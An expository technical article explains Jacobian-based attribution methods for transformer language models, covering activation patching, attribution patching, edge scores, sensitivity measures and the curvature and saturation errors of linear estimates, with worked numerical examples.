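# Jacobian-based attribution in transformer networks: what it measures and where it misleads

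## Transformers, derivatives and the question of where a computation happens

Jacobian-based attribution methods estimate which internal parts of a neural network cause a given output. They use derivatives to measure how much the output would change if a number inside the network changed slightly, and they rank the parts by the result. Researchers apply them mostly to transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, as part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can follow. Their main attraction is that they take much less computation than testing each part directly, which requires changing the part and rerunning the network. A large model can have billions of parts to test.

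### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the decoder-only design, in which each position draws on itself and on earlier positions but never on later ones. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, and that vector is the starting value of the residual stream at its position. Every layer then adds to the stream twice, once from its attention heads and once from a small feed-forward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron):

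$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x^{l-1}), \qquad x^{l} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^l(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information between positions. At position $i$, a head computes a query vector from the residual stream, and at every position $j$ up to $i$ it computes a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of the key's dimension, gives one score per position. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which yields positive weights that sum to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, mapped back to the width of the residual stream.

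The MLP processes each position independently. One matrix multiplies the residual stream, a non-linear function acts on each resulting number separately, and a second matrix maps the results back to the stream. The values between the two matrices are the neurons' activations, so each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. A normalisation step before each attention block and each MLP keeps the vectors at a steady size. LayerNorm subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. RMSNorm, which models such as Llama 2 use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

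After the last layer, a final normalisation and an unembedding matrix map the residual stream to one score, called a logit, per vocabulary token. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The final residual stream is the sum of everything the components added at that position. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that the logits are therefore also a sum, with one term per component, if we hold the scale factor of the last normalisation fixed.

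### Derivatives, Jacobians and the backward pass

For a function with one input and one output, the derivative is the rate at which the output changes with the input. A function with several inputs and one output has one such rate per input, and together these rates form the gradient. If the function also has several outputs, the rates form a matrix called the Jacobian. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) defines its entry in row $j$ and column $i$ as the partial derivative of output $j$ with respect to input $i$, so each row is the gradient of one output.

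Take a function with two inputs and two outputs:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 x_2,\; x_1 + x_2^2), \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} x_2 & x_1 \\ 1 & 2x_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

At the point $(2, 3)$ the outputs are 6 and 11, and the Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 1 & 6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $x_2$ increases by 0.1, the second column gives predicted changes of 0.2 and 0.6, and the true changes are 0.2 and 0.61. If $x_2$ increases by 1, the predicted changes are 2 and 6, and the true changes are 2 and 7. The Jacobian describes the function at one point, so where the function curves, its predictions become less accurate as the step grows.

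The chain rule extends this to functions in sequence: the Jacobian of "first $f$, then $g$" is the Jacobian of $g$, taken at the output of $f$, times the Jacobian of $f$. A transformer is a long sequence of this kind. If one stacks the residual streams of all positions into a single vector, the Jacobian from layer $\ell$ to the last layer $L$ is the product $J_L J_{L-1} \cdots J_{\ell+1}$. Since each layer adds to the stream, each factor has the form $I + A$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $A$ is the Jacobian of what the layer adds. For two layers the product expands to

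$$(I + A_2)(I + A_1) = I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2 A_1$$

Each of the four terms corresponds to one route a small change can take: past both layers, through the first only, through the second only, or through both. The derivative is the sum of these terms, some of which may have opposite signs.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, describes the same idea for pairs of positions. A small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ shifts the final-layer stream at position $t$ and every later position. To first order, a separate Jacobian describes the shift at each position.

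Computing such a matrix in full is expensive. Computing its product with one vector is cheap. Suppose the quantity of interest in the example is the first output minus the second, a metric with gradient $(1, -1)$. Multiplying this row by the Jacobian gives

$$(1, -1)\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 1 & 6 \end{pmatrix} = (2, -4),$$

which is the gradient of the metric with respect to the two inputs. This is a vector-Jacobian product. In a deep network, software runs the model forward, keeps the intermediate values, then starts from the metric's gradient and multiplies by one layer's Jacobian after another, going backwards. At each step a row vector meets a matrix and the result is again a row vector, so the software never has to build the large matrix. Blondel and Roulet put the cost of the whole procedure at roughly twice that of evaluating the function, and *A Review of automatic differentiation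 and its efficient implementation* (2018) gives an upper bound of four times. The price is memory, because the backward pass needs the stored values of every layer.

The row vector that reaches a given layer is the gradient of the metric with respect to that layer's activations, so one backward pass gives the derivative of a single metric with respect to every activation in the network. Forward mode instead pushes a change in one input through to the outputs, and needs $n$ passes to compute the same gradient for a function of $n$ inputs (*Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, 2015). The advantage of the backward pass shrinks when the output is a long vector, because each pass yields only one row of the Jacobian and the full Jacobian needs one pass per output dimension. If the residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, that means 4,096 passes for one output position on one prompt. Forward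 mode doesn't reduce this number, because the input is just as wide.

### Four things "locating" can mean

Papers that try to locate a computation do not all look for the same thing. A toy circuit from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the differences. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", and only two components matter. An attention head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two embeddings by raising the logit of "Prize".

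- **Which input tokens matter?** Both "Nobel" and "Peace" do. Input attribution gives each token a score and is silent about the machinery in between.
- **Which components matter?** The head and the neuron.
- **Which paths carry the information?** There are three: from "Nobel" into the head, from the head into the neuron, and from "Peace" into the neuron.
- **Which variable is stored where?** After the first layer, the fact that the previous word was "Nobel" is present in the residual stream at the position of "Peace".

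Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Suppose component A influences the output and component B lies downstream of it. A may act only through B, or it may act on the output directly while B reads A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda note that experiments that change whole components give the same results in both cases, and that only experiments on single paths can distinguish them. To find variables, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from an activation. Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows that the activation and the property are correlated, but not whether the model uses the information.

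### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

The standard experiment for components is activation patching, which requires two matched prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use prompts from the indirect object identification task. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the correct continuation becomes "John". The prompts have the same length and grammar, so every activation in one has a counterpart in the other.

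The procedure takes three runs. The experimenter runs the clean prompt and saves the activations, then runs the corrupted prompt and records the output. In the third run the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but with one activation overwritten by its saved clean value, and the rest of the network computes onwards from there. A natural metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Zhang and Nanda rescale it so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for full recovery of the clean one:

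$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the difference were 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and 1.5 after the patch, the score would be 0.75. The score becomes unstable when the two prompts give nearly equal results, because the denominator is then close to zero. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which applies a restoration score of the same form to models counting characters, keeps only prompt pairs whose clean and corrupted performance differ by more than 0.5.

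Copying clean values into the corrupted run goes by the name of denoising. The reverse, noising, puts a corrupted value into the clean run and measures what breaks. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, take noising as their ground truth. For a node $n$, meaning one component at one token position, and a metric $\mathcal{L}$, they define the effect as

$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\text{clean run with } n \leftarrow n(x^{\text{corrupted}})\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\text{clean run}\big)$$

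Denoising tests whether a clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it, so the two can identify different components. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, with random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both embeddings, because corrupting any of them stops the model from predicting "Prize". Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's output doesn't recover the prediction while the embedding of "Peace" is still corrupted, whereas the neuron's clean output already contains everything computed before it. This circuit behaves like an AND gate. When two components are redundant, as in an OR gate, restoring either one restores the behaviour, but corrupting only one has no effect.

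The corrupted prompt also determines what the experiment can detect, because patching traces only what differs between the two runs. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" changes both the name of the indirect object and its place in the sentence. Among the alternatives Heimersheim and Nanda list, "Mary and John … Mary" changes the name but leaves the indirect object in second place, and "John and Mary … Alice" removes the repeated name, which exposes the components that detect repetition. A component that handles English grammar will score near zero on all of these, however much the model depends on it.

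### Total, direct and indirect effects

When an experimenter patches a component and lets the rest of the network respond, the change in the output is the component's total effect. McGrath and colleagues also define a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the output when the component takes its new value and every other component keeps its original one, so the change reaches the logits only along the residual stream. The indirect effect is the change that passes through later components. The experimenter measures it by keeping the component at its original value and giving later components the values they took in response to the patch.

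Only components at the final token position can directly affect the next-token prediction, because information from earlier positions must pass through an attention head to reach it. With the last normalisation held fixed, computing a direct effect takes only one multiplication by the unembedding matrix. However, as Kramár and colleagues observe, direct effects miss every component that contributes only through other components. McGrath and colleagues compared direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter language model and found them poorly correlated in all but the late layers, in part because later layers compensated for the disabled part.

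Older work uses "total effect" and "indirect effect" differently. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought the terms to language models in a study of gender bias, where the cause is a change to the input. In its worked example, a small GPT-2 model given "The nurse said that" assigned "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect of this edit is the proportional change in the ratio, $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$. The indirect effect of a neuron is the change that results when the original sentence is kept and only that neuron is set to the value it would have had under "man". This operation is activation patching, and McGrath and colleagues call its result a total effect. Kramár and colleagues also define the total effect for a component, and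 treat it as the sum of a direct and an indirect effect.

### The cost of trying everything

Each patch requires its own forward pass. This is practical for coarse parts such as attention heads, since the smallest standard GPT-2 model has only 144 of them and 144 forward passes on short sentences take little time. Neurons require far more passes because each one counts separately at every token position. Kramár and colleagues report that a prompt of 1,024 tokens contains 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. At a thousand forward passes a second, patching them all for a single pair of prompts would take about a month. Averaging over many pairs multiplies that time, and testing the connections between nodes increases it much further.

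Most of that effort would be wasted, since case studies of particular behaviours tend to trace them to a small fraction of the network. Researchers wanted a way to rank the candidates with little compute, so that they could run real patches only on the highest-ranked ones. The backward pass supplies the slope of the metric at every node, and attribution patching uses those slopes to estimate all 2.7 billion effects from two forward passes and one backward pass.

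## How a Jacobian becomes an attribution score

A slope gives the change in the metric per unit of movement in an activation. To turn it into a score, researchers must choose how far and in which direction the activation should move. Existing scores differ mainly in this choice, and two of them can rank the same components in opposite orders.

The practice began with images, when Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the gradient of an image classifier's score for one class with respect to every pixel. A single backward pass produces a saliency map, which is brightest at the pixels where a small change would most affect the class score. The maps outlined objects well enough to serve as the starting point for an image-segmentation algorithm, so no network had to be trained for segmentation.

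Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, brought gradients inside the transformer. They differentiated the hidden vectors of BERT, a text encoder in which every position attends to every other, to find out how much each input token shapes each hidden vector. If $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $e_j^l$ is the residual stream at position $j$ after layer $l$, their measure, Hidden Token Attribution, is

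$$c_{i,j}^l = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_i \rVert_2}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_k \rVert_2}$$

The numerator expresses the size of a Jacobian as one number, and the denominator makes the shares for each hidden vector add up to 1. Brunner and colleagues computed these shares for 408 examples (21,723 tokens) from a corpus of paraphrased sentences. The token at a vector's own position had a median share of 30.6% after the first of BERT's 12 layers, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. The examples averaged 58 tokens, so an equal split would give each token about 1.7%. A vector's own token always had the largest share through layer 3, but another token had the largest share in 18% of cases by layer 6 and in 30% in the last two layers. Most of the remaining share came from close neighbours.

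Brunner and colleagues called these shares contributions, but a vector can hold ample information about a token whose share is low. In the same paper, a learned linear map followed by a search for the nearest token in the sentence recovered the original token from 93% of the last-layer vectors, so a token with a tenth of the total share was still almost always identifiable. The share measures how strongly a vector responds to small changes in a token's embedding. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) extended the measure to single attention heads. Differentiating a head's output with respect to the vectors entering its layer describes what the head does locally, while differentiating with respect to the input tokens also accounts for the mixing in earlier layers.

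### Sensitivity: the length of a gradient

Someone who cares about only one property of the output doesn't need the whole Jacobian. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, start from the vector $y$ at the last position, taken after the final normalisation, which the unembedding matrix $W$ turns into next-token logits. With $J_t = \partial y/\partial x_t$ for the input token at position $t$, and a direction $v$ that stands for the property of interest, they define

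$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^\top J_t \rVert_2$$

With $v^\top y$ as the metric, the influence of a token is the length of its gradient, and one backward pass covers every token.

A small perturbation $\delta$ of token $t$'s embedding changes $v^\top y$ by about $v^\top J_t\,\delta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that change is at most $\lVert v^\top J_t\rVert_2\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, with equality when $\delta$ points along the gradient. The influence $\lVert v^\top J_t\rVert_2$ is therefore the largest displacement along $v$ that a perturbation can cause, per unit of its length. This maximum is taken over all directions, including those that no real change of wording would produce.

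Liu and colleagues propose three directions for $v$. In Semantic Scope, $v$ is the row of $W$ that belongs to a target token, so $v^\top y$ is that token's logit and the scores form a saliency map over words. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, this method attributed the prediction "liberal" mainly to the input token "Columbia", and "conservative" to "the South".

Temperature Scope sets $v$ to $\hat y = y/\lVert y\rVert_2$, the direction of $y$. The logits are $\lVert y\rVert_2\,(W\hat y)$, so a longer $y$ sharpens the predicted distribution, as a lower sampling temperature does. Since the derivative of $\lVert y\rVert_2$ is $\hat y^\top J_t$, the score measures a token's influence on the model's confidence. In models with RMSNorm, dividing by the root mean square would by itself give every $y$ the same length. The length varies only because the normalisation then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight,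 so the score depends entirely on those weights. Liu and colleagues recommend Temperature Scope for number sequences. When LLaMA-3.2 continued a chaotic series, the score was high for earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one. For a random walk, it was highest for recent values. The first few tokens also scored high, which Liu and colleagues attribute to attention sinks, where heads place large weights on the earliest positions whatever the content.

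Fisher Scope covers the whole predicted distribution. The obvious metric would be the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between the original distribution and the perturbed one. It is zero when nothing has changed and can't go below zero, so its gradient vanishes at the starting point and a first-order score would be zero for every token. The second-order term survives:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\delta) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top J_t^\top F J_t\,\delta, \qquad F = W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W$$

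Here $p$ is the predicted distribution, and the Fisher information matrix $F$ can be computed from $p$ and $W$ without another pass through the network. Averaged over random directions of $\delta$, the divergence is proportional to $\sum_i \lambda_i \lVert u_i^\top J_t\rVert_2^2$, where $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $F$. Fisher Scope keeps only the leading eigenvector, $v = u_1$, so it needs one backward pass rather than one per eigenvector. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, $\lambda_1$ was on average only about 37% of the sum of the eigenvalues, but using 256 eigenvectors barely improved the results on the test described next.

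For that test, Liu and colleagues ranked the tokens of each prompt, replaced the embeddings of the top 5, 10 and 20% with zeros, and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They tested six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, where predicting the last word requires the wider context, and on 1,000 German–English translations. For each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, they compared the best of the three Scopes with the best baseline. The Scope did better in ten, and one comparison was inconclusive. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a zero input to the real one, did better in the remaining comparison, translation with Gemma-3 4B.

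The margins are small. For LLaMA-3.2 1B on LAMBADA, the average fall was 1.32 with Fisher Scope, 1.28 with the best baseline and 0.26 with random tokens. The largest winning margin in any setting was 0.16. The comparison also favours the Scopes somewhat, because it compares the best of three Scopes with the best of two gradient baselines, chosen on the same passages. It is more surprising that Fisher and Temperature Scope, which don't use the correct token, matched or beat the methods that do in most settings. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that shift the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on.

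### Multiplying by the activation

A sensitivity score treats every activation as if it could move the same distance. Inside a network this is a poor assumption, since one neuron may have a value of 10 and another 0.01. Multiplying the gradient by the activation corrects for size. Write $h$ for an activation, $m$ for the metric and $g = \partial m/\partial h$ for the gradient. A linear approximation gives

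$$m(h) - m(0) \approx g \cdot h$$

The right-hand side estimates how much the metric would fall if someone set the activation to zero and recomputed the rest of the network. This estimate can be called a contribution if zero is a sensible stand-in for absence. Zero is usually sensible for a neuron, which adds nothing to the residual stream when its activation is zero, but not for the residual stream as a whole, which is never all zeros in normal use.

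The name "gradient times input" is used for more than one quantity. The baseline in Liu and colleagues' test multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and takes the length of the result, while the estimate above takes the sum. If the products in two coordinates are 3 and −3, the sum is 0 and the length is about 4.2. Only the sum approximates the effect of removing the activation, including the sign of that effect.

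In that test, gradient times input and Semantic Scope gave similar results, with average falls of 1.28 and 1.30 for LLaMA-3.2 1B on LAMBADA, possibly because token embeddings don't differ much in size, so multiplying by them changes the ranking little. The two scores can differ more where activations vary more.

### Multiplying by the difference: attribution patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from the other prompt, so the relevant distance is the difference between the two values. Let $f(h)$ be the metric when the activation has the value $h$, the prompt stays fixed and everything downstream recomputes. A Taylor expansion around the current value $h$ gives, for a replacement $h'$,

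$$f(h') - f(h) = g\cdot(h'-h) + \tfrac12 (h'-h)^\top H\,(h'-h) + \dots$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The left-hand side is the result of activation patching. Attribution patching keeps the first term on the right and drops the rest.

*Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt and multiplies it by the clean activation minus the corrupted one, which approximates denoising. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) takes the gradient on the clean prompt and multiplies it by the corrupted activation minus the clean one, which approximates noising. The two scores estimate the effects of different experiments, even though the arithmetic is the same.

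Syed and colleagues point out that KL divergence from the clean output can't be used as the metric, because its gradient on the clean prompt is zero, which makes every score zero. They use task metrics such as the logit difference instead. The same problem led to Fisher Scope.

Because the estimate is linear, an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. Nanda warns that scores don't add this way across layers. A head in layer 8 may differ between the prompts partly because a head in layer 7 differs, so adding their scores can count the same change twice.

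Nanda estimates a reduction in compute of about 30,000 times for GPT-2 XL when scoring each of its 1,200 attention heads at each position of a 100-token prompt. This estimate counts the backward pass as two forward passes, but a backward pass can take less time than that. In one example from Liu and colleagues, it took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 for the forward pass, because the software skipped the gradients for the model's parameters, which are needed only for training.

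When researchers use the scores only to choose which components to patch, as Nanda recommends, a missed component does more harm than a false alarm, because patching will expose the false alarm but nobody checks a component that scored near zero.

### One metric, three rankings

A metric with two activations is enough to make the scores disagree. Let

$$m = 2a + ab$$

with $(a, b) = (1, 3)$ on the clean prompt and $(0.9, -1)$ on the corrupted one. The metric is 5 on the clean prompt and 0.9 on the corrupted one. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $2 + b$, which is 5 on the clean prompt, and the gradient with respect to $b$ is $a$, which is 1.

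| Quantity, at the clean prompt | $a$ | $b$ | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 5 | 1 | Change in $m$ per unit of movement |
| Gradient × activation | 5 | 3 | Fall in $m$ if the activation becomes 0 |
| Gradient × difference | −0.5 | −4 | Change in $m$ if the activation takes its corrupted value |
| Activation patching | −0.5 | −4 | The same change, measured directly |

Sensitivity ranks $a$ first by a factor of five. Gradient times activation gives the same order with a smaller gap. The counterfactual score, gradient times difference, ranks $b$ first by a factor of eight, because $a$ hardly changes between the prompts and $b$ changes a lot. All three scores are valid. An engineer looking for where a small nudge would have the most effect would look at $a$, while a researcher studying why the model answers these two prompts differently would look at $b$. The counterfactual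 score depends on the pair of prompts, so if $b$ had been 3 on both, its score would have been zero.

The estimates for single patches are exact here because $m$ is linear in $a$ when $b$ is fixed and linear in $b$ when $a$ is fixed. Patching both activations at once changes the metric by $0.9 - 5 = -4.1$, while the separate scores add up to $-4.5$. The gap of 0.4 is the interaction, which is the product of the two activation changes, $(-0.1)\times(-4)$. Scores computed one activation at a time cannot capture this interaction, whether they come from gradients or from real patches.

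The interaction also makes the effects depend on the direction of patching. On the corrupted prompt, the gradients are 1 for $a$ and 0.9 for $b$, so moving each activation to its clean value gives effects of 0.1 and 3.6, which are also exact. The effect of $a$ is five times larger in one direction than the other because its slope depends on $b$.

### Scores for edges

To test a single connection, an experimenter must change only the copy of a component's output that one later component receives. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, which makes 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. The later head in each pair reads the residual stream separately for its queries, keys and values, so there are 28,512 edges between heads, and MLPs add more.

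Syed and colleagues obtain a score for all of them from the same single backward pass. Their method, edge attribution patching, relies on the fact that a component's input is the residual stream, which is a plain sum of earlier outputs. If the output $u$ of an earlier component changes by some vector, the input $z_v$ of the later component $v$ changes by that same vector. The gradient for the edge is therefore the gradient at $z_v$:

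$$s(u \to v) = (u_{\text{corrupted}} - u_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_v}$$

All edges into $v$ share one gradient, which the backward pass has already computed, so scoring each edge takes only a dot product. Syed and colleagues average the scores over a set of prompt pairs, rank the edges by absolute value and keep the top $k$ as a candidate circuit.

A component's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges, because by the chain rule the gradient at $u$ is the sum of the gradients at everything that reads $u$, including the final unembedding. A head whose two outgoing edges score +2 and −2 therefore has a component score of zero, and a search over components alone would miss it.

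### A sum over paths

Even a single edge score combines many routes, because after reaching $v$ the change spreads through all the layers that follow. The expansion given earlier for two layers lists these routes for any number of blocks $L$, where $A_\ell$ is again the Jacobian of what block $\ell$ adds to the stream:

$$(I + A_L)\cdots(I + A_1) = I + \sum_i A_i + \sum_{i<j} A_j A_i + \dots + A_L\cdots A_1$$

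There are $2^L$ terms, one for each set of blocks that a change can pass through. A model with 32 blocks has about 4.3 billion terms. One bypasses every block, 32 go through a single block, 496 go through two, and so on. Treating attention and MLP as separate blocks raises the number to $2^{64}$, and each attention term splits again into one term per head.

The expansion shows which paths each score includes. With the final normalisation held fixed, a component's direct effect corresponds to the term that bypasses all later blocks. The score of an edge from $u$ to $v$ sums every path from $u$ whose first stop is $v$, and the score of a component sums all its paths. The backward pass adds these paths without computing any of them separately, so its result can't show which ones mattered. For example, if two blocks act on a single number, with $A_1 = 0.5$ and $A_2 = -0.4$, the derivative is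 $1 + 0.5 - 0.4 - 0.2 = 0.9$. This is close to the 1 that the bypass alone would give, although both blocks have substantial effects.

A path term also shouldn't be read as the output of a network with only that path. Each $A_\ell$ is a derivative at the activations of the actual run. Deleting an earlier block would change those activations, and therefore the later derivatives.

### What the Jacobian of a single block omits

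Some researchers study the factors of this product one at a time. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the full Jacobian of every block in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B at 1,000 text samples and examined the singular values and eigenvalues. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches different directions, and eigenvalues show whether it also rotates them. In all three models, about 98% of the eigenvalues of the averaged block Jacobians came in complex pairs, which correspond to rotation combined with stretching or shrinking. In Llama, the early blocks behaved mostly like rotations, while the late ones were closer to symmetric matrices, which only stretch and shrink.

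They then multiplied the blocks together and measured the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that share most of the stretching. It was about 436 out of 4,096 dimensions for Llama's last block alone, and 6.7 for all 32 blocks. Training produces much of this narrowing. The effective rank of OLMo's full product fell from about 326 at random initialisation to about 42 at the end of pretraining.

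The method limits how far these numbers apply. Fernando and Guitchounts took the last token's activation from a real text but passed it through an isolated copy of each block as if it were the only token. With one token there is only one attention score, and its softmax is always 1, so queries and keys have no effect. Attention reduces to a fixed linear map applied to the token's normalised vector.

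A decomposition from Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, shows what drops out. For one attention head with input vectors $X$, attention weights $A$, and matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ that compute the values and write the output, a small change $\delta X$ produces

$$\delta Y = (\delta A)\,X W_V W_O + A\,(\delta X)\,W_V W_O$$

The first term is routing, where the change alters the queries and keys, so the head draws on different tokens. The second is mixing, where the attention weights stay fixed and are applied to the changed content. With a single token, $A$ is always 1, so $\delta A$ is zero and the routing term disappears. The one-token calculation also distorts the mixing term, because it gives the token a weight of 1 and includes no changes from other tokens. In a longer text, a token usually gives itself a weight below 1 and is also affected by changes in other tokens.

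Leaving out routing is unlikely to be a minor omission. Jaca and colleagues measured how widely attention spreads in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using the entropy of the weights relative to its maximum, and found values between 0.4 and 0.8 across heads and layers. Routing disappears only when a head puts all its weight on one token, so it stayed active in that model. They also estimated the largest singular value of the attention Jacobian for the full sequence. It exceeded 1 at every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, which a one-token calculation cannot show. They multiplied the Jacobian by single vectors instead of computing the full matrix, which would have about 168 billion entries for a 100-token prompt at a width of 4,096.

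This weakens Fernando and Guitchounts's conclusion that the bottleneck is an upper bound on how many independent features a forward pass can carry from embedding to logit. Their product leaves out every route through another position. Effective rank also measures how unevenly the stretching is distributed, and directions with small singular values still pass something on. The narrowing is a property of the one-token product and suggests that the blocks' own processing is highly selective, but it doesn't set a limit for a whole prompt.

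In *Analyzing Spectral Information of Transformers*, a preliminary 2025 workshop paper, Vo and Tong kept the surrounding tokens in the input and differentiated GPT-2's attention and MLP blocks separately with respect to the last token's residual stream. This captures how the last token affects its own attention weights, but not the effects of changes at other positions. The largest singular values were high in the first and last layers and mostly 15 to 45 in the layers between them. Attention had a higher ratio of the second singular value to the first than the MLPs did, which indicates that its effect is less concentrated. The paper draws the opposite conclusion from this ratio, reporting that attention concentrates its effect in fewer directions.

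Attribution patching avoids the one-token limitation because its backward pass runs through the whole prompt. The gradient at each activation therefore includes routing, mixing and every later position that can affect the metric. Such derivatives can be very accurate for small changes. Jaca and colleagues perturbed a token's embedding and followed the disturbance through the layers. In the middle of the network, its size grew with the initial size to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, compared with 1 for a linear response.

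## Mathematical analysis: the errors a local derivative must make

Very small disturbances pass through a transformer almost linearly, but a patch is seldom small, because two prompts can produce very different activations. Some of the errors in a linear estimate of the patch's effect follow from calculus alone, so simple examples can show their size and sign without a model.

### The terms that attribution patching drops

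Let $\delta = h' - h$ be the change that a patch makes to an activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error of attribution patching into two parts:

$$f(h+\delta) - f(h) - g\cdot\delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the Hessian $H$ is the rate at which the slope for coordinate $i$ changes as coordinate $j$ moves. The product $\delta^\top H\delta$ measures the metric's curvature in the direction of the patch. The linear estimate tends to be too low when this product is positive and too high when it is negative. The remainder $\Phi$ contains all terms of third order and above.

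The earlier example $x_1 + x_2^2$ shows the first part alone. Its second derivative in $x_2$ is 2, so the quadratic term is 1 for a step of 1 and 0.01 for a step of 0.1, which exactly matches the errors in the linear predictions. A step ten times shorter reduces the error a hundredfold but the predicted change only tenfold. This is a reason to trust the method more for single neurons than for whole layers, where a patch changes much more of the signal.

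Zhang and Wang bound the remainder by assuming that the Hessian changes at a rate of at most $L_3$ along the straight line from $h$ to $h'$, which gives $|\Phi(\delta)| \le L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$. Softmax and the smooth activation functions GELU and SiLU satisfy the assumption, and so does normalisation as long as the vector's variance stays away from zero. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has no second derivative at zero, so the bound doesn't cover a patch that moves a ReLU input across zero.

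The Hessian here is taken of the metric with respect to the patched activation, so it includes the curvature of every later layer. A neuron's activation function may be nearly linear at the current point while the neuron's output changes attention weights several layers later. Zhang and Wang therefore compute the quadratic term for the whole downstream network, which takes one more backward pass, rather than inferring it from the curvature of the neuron's activation function.

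The Hessian also accounts for the interaction in the earlier example, $m = 2a + ab$. Its diagonal entries are zero, so the estimates for single patches were exact. Its off-diagonal entries are 1, which accounts for the 0.4 missing from the separate scores when both activations changed. With $n$ components there are about $n^2/2$ pairs of components, so nobody computes all the off-diagonal entries for a large model.

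### Saturation

Attention weights can't go above 1 or below 0, so their slope flattens out near both limits. Kramár and colleagues point out that if only one key varies, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid. Let $z$ be that key's score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other scores. The weight on the key is then

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)\,\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)$$

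Suppose $z$ is 6 on the clean prompt and a patch moves it to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.878. The slope at 6 is about 0.0025, and multiplying it by the change in $z$, −8, gives a predicted change of −0.020, which is about 45 times too small. A researcher who ranked components by this score would probably overlook a key that almost completely controls where the head attends.

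The reverse patch moves $z$ from −2 to 6, and the weight rises by 0.878. The slope at −2 is 0.105, which predicts a rise of 0.840. So the same two points give a useless estimate or a good one, depending on where we take the gradient. The good estimate is partly luck, because the sigmoid first becomes steeper than its tangent at −2 and then flattens, and over a distance of 8 the two errors nearly cancel. If the patch stopped at 2, the true change would be 0.762 and the prediction 0.420. If it went on to 14, the predicted change would be 1.68, although an attention weight cannot exceed 1.

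Adding the quadratic term doesn't make either estimate accurate. At 6 it raises the predicted fall from 0.020 to 0.098, still far short of 0.878. At −2 it raises the prediction from 0.840, which was adequate, to 3.40. Both patches are so long that the remainder $\Phi$ outweighs the quadratic term, which should have been the leading correction. Zhang and Wang warn of this overshoot and split long patches into several shorter steps.

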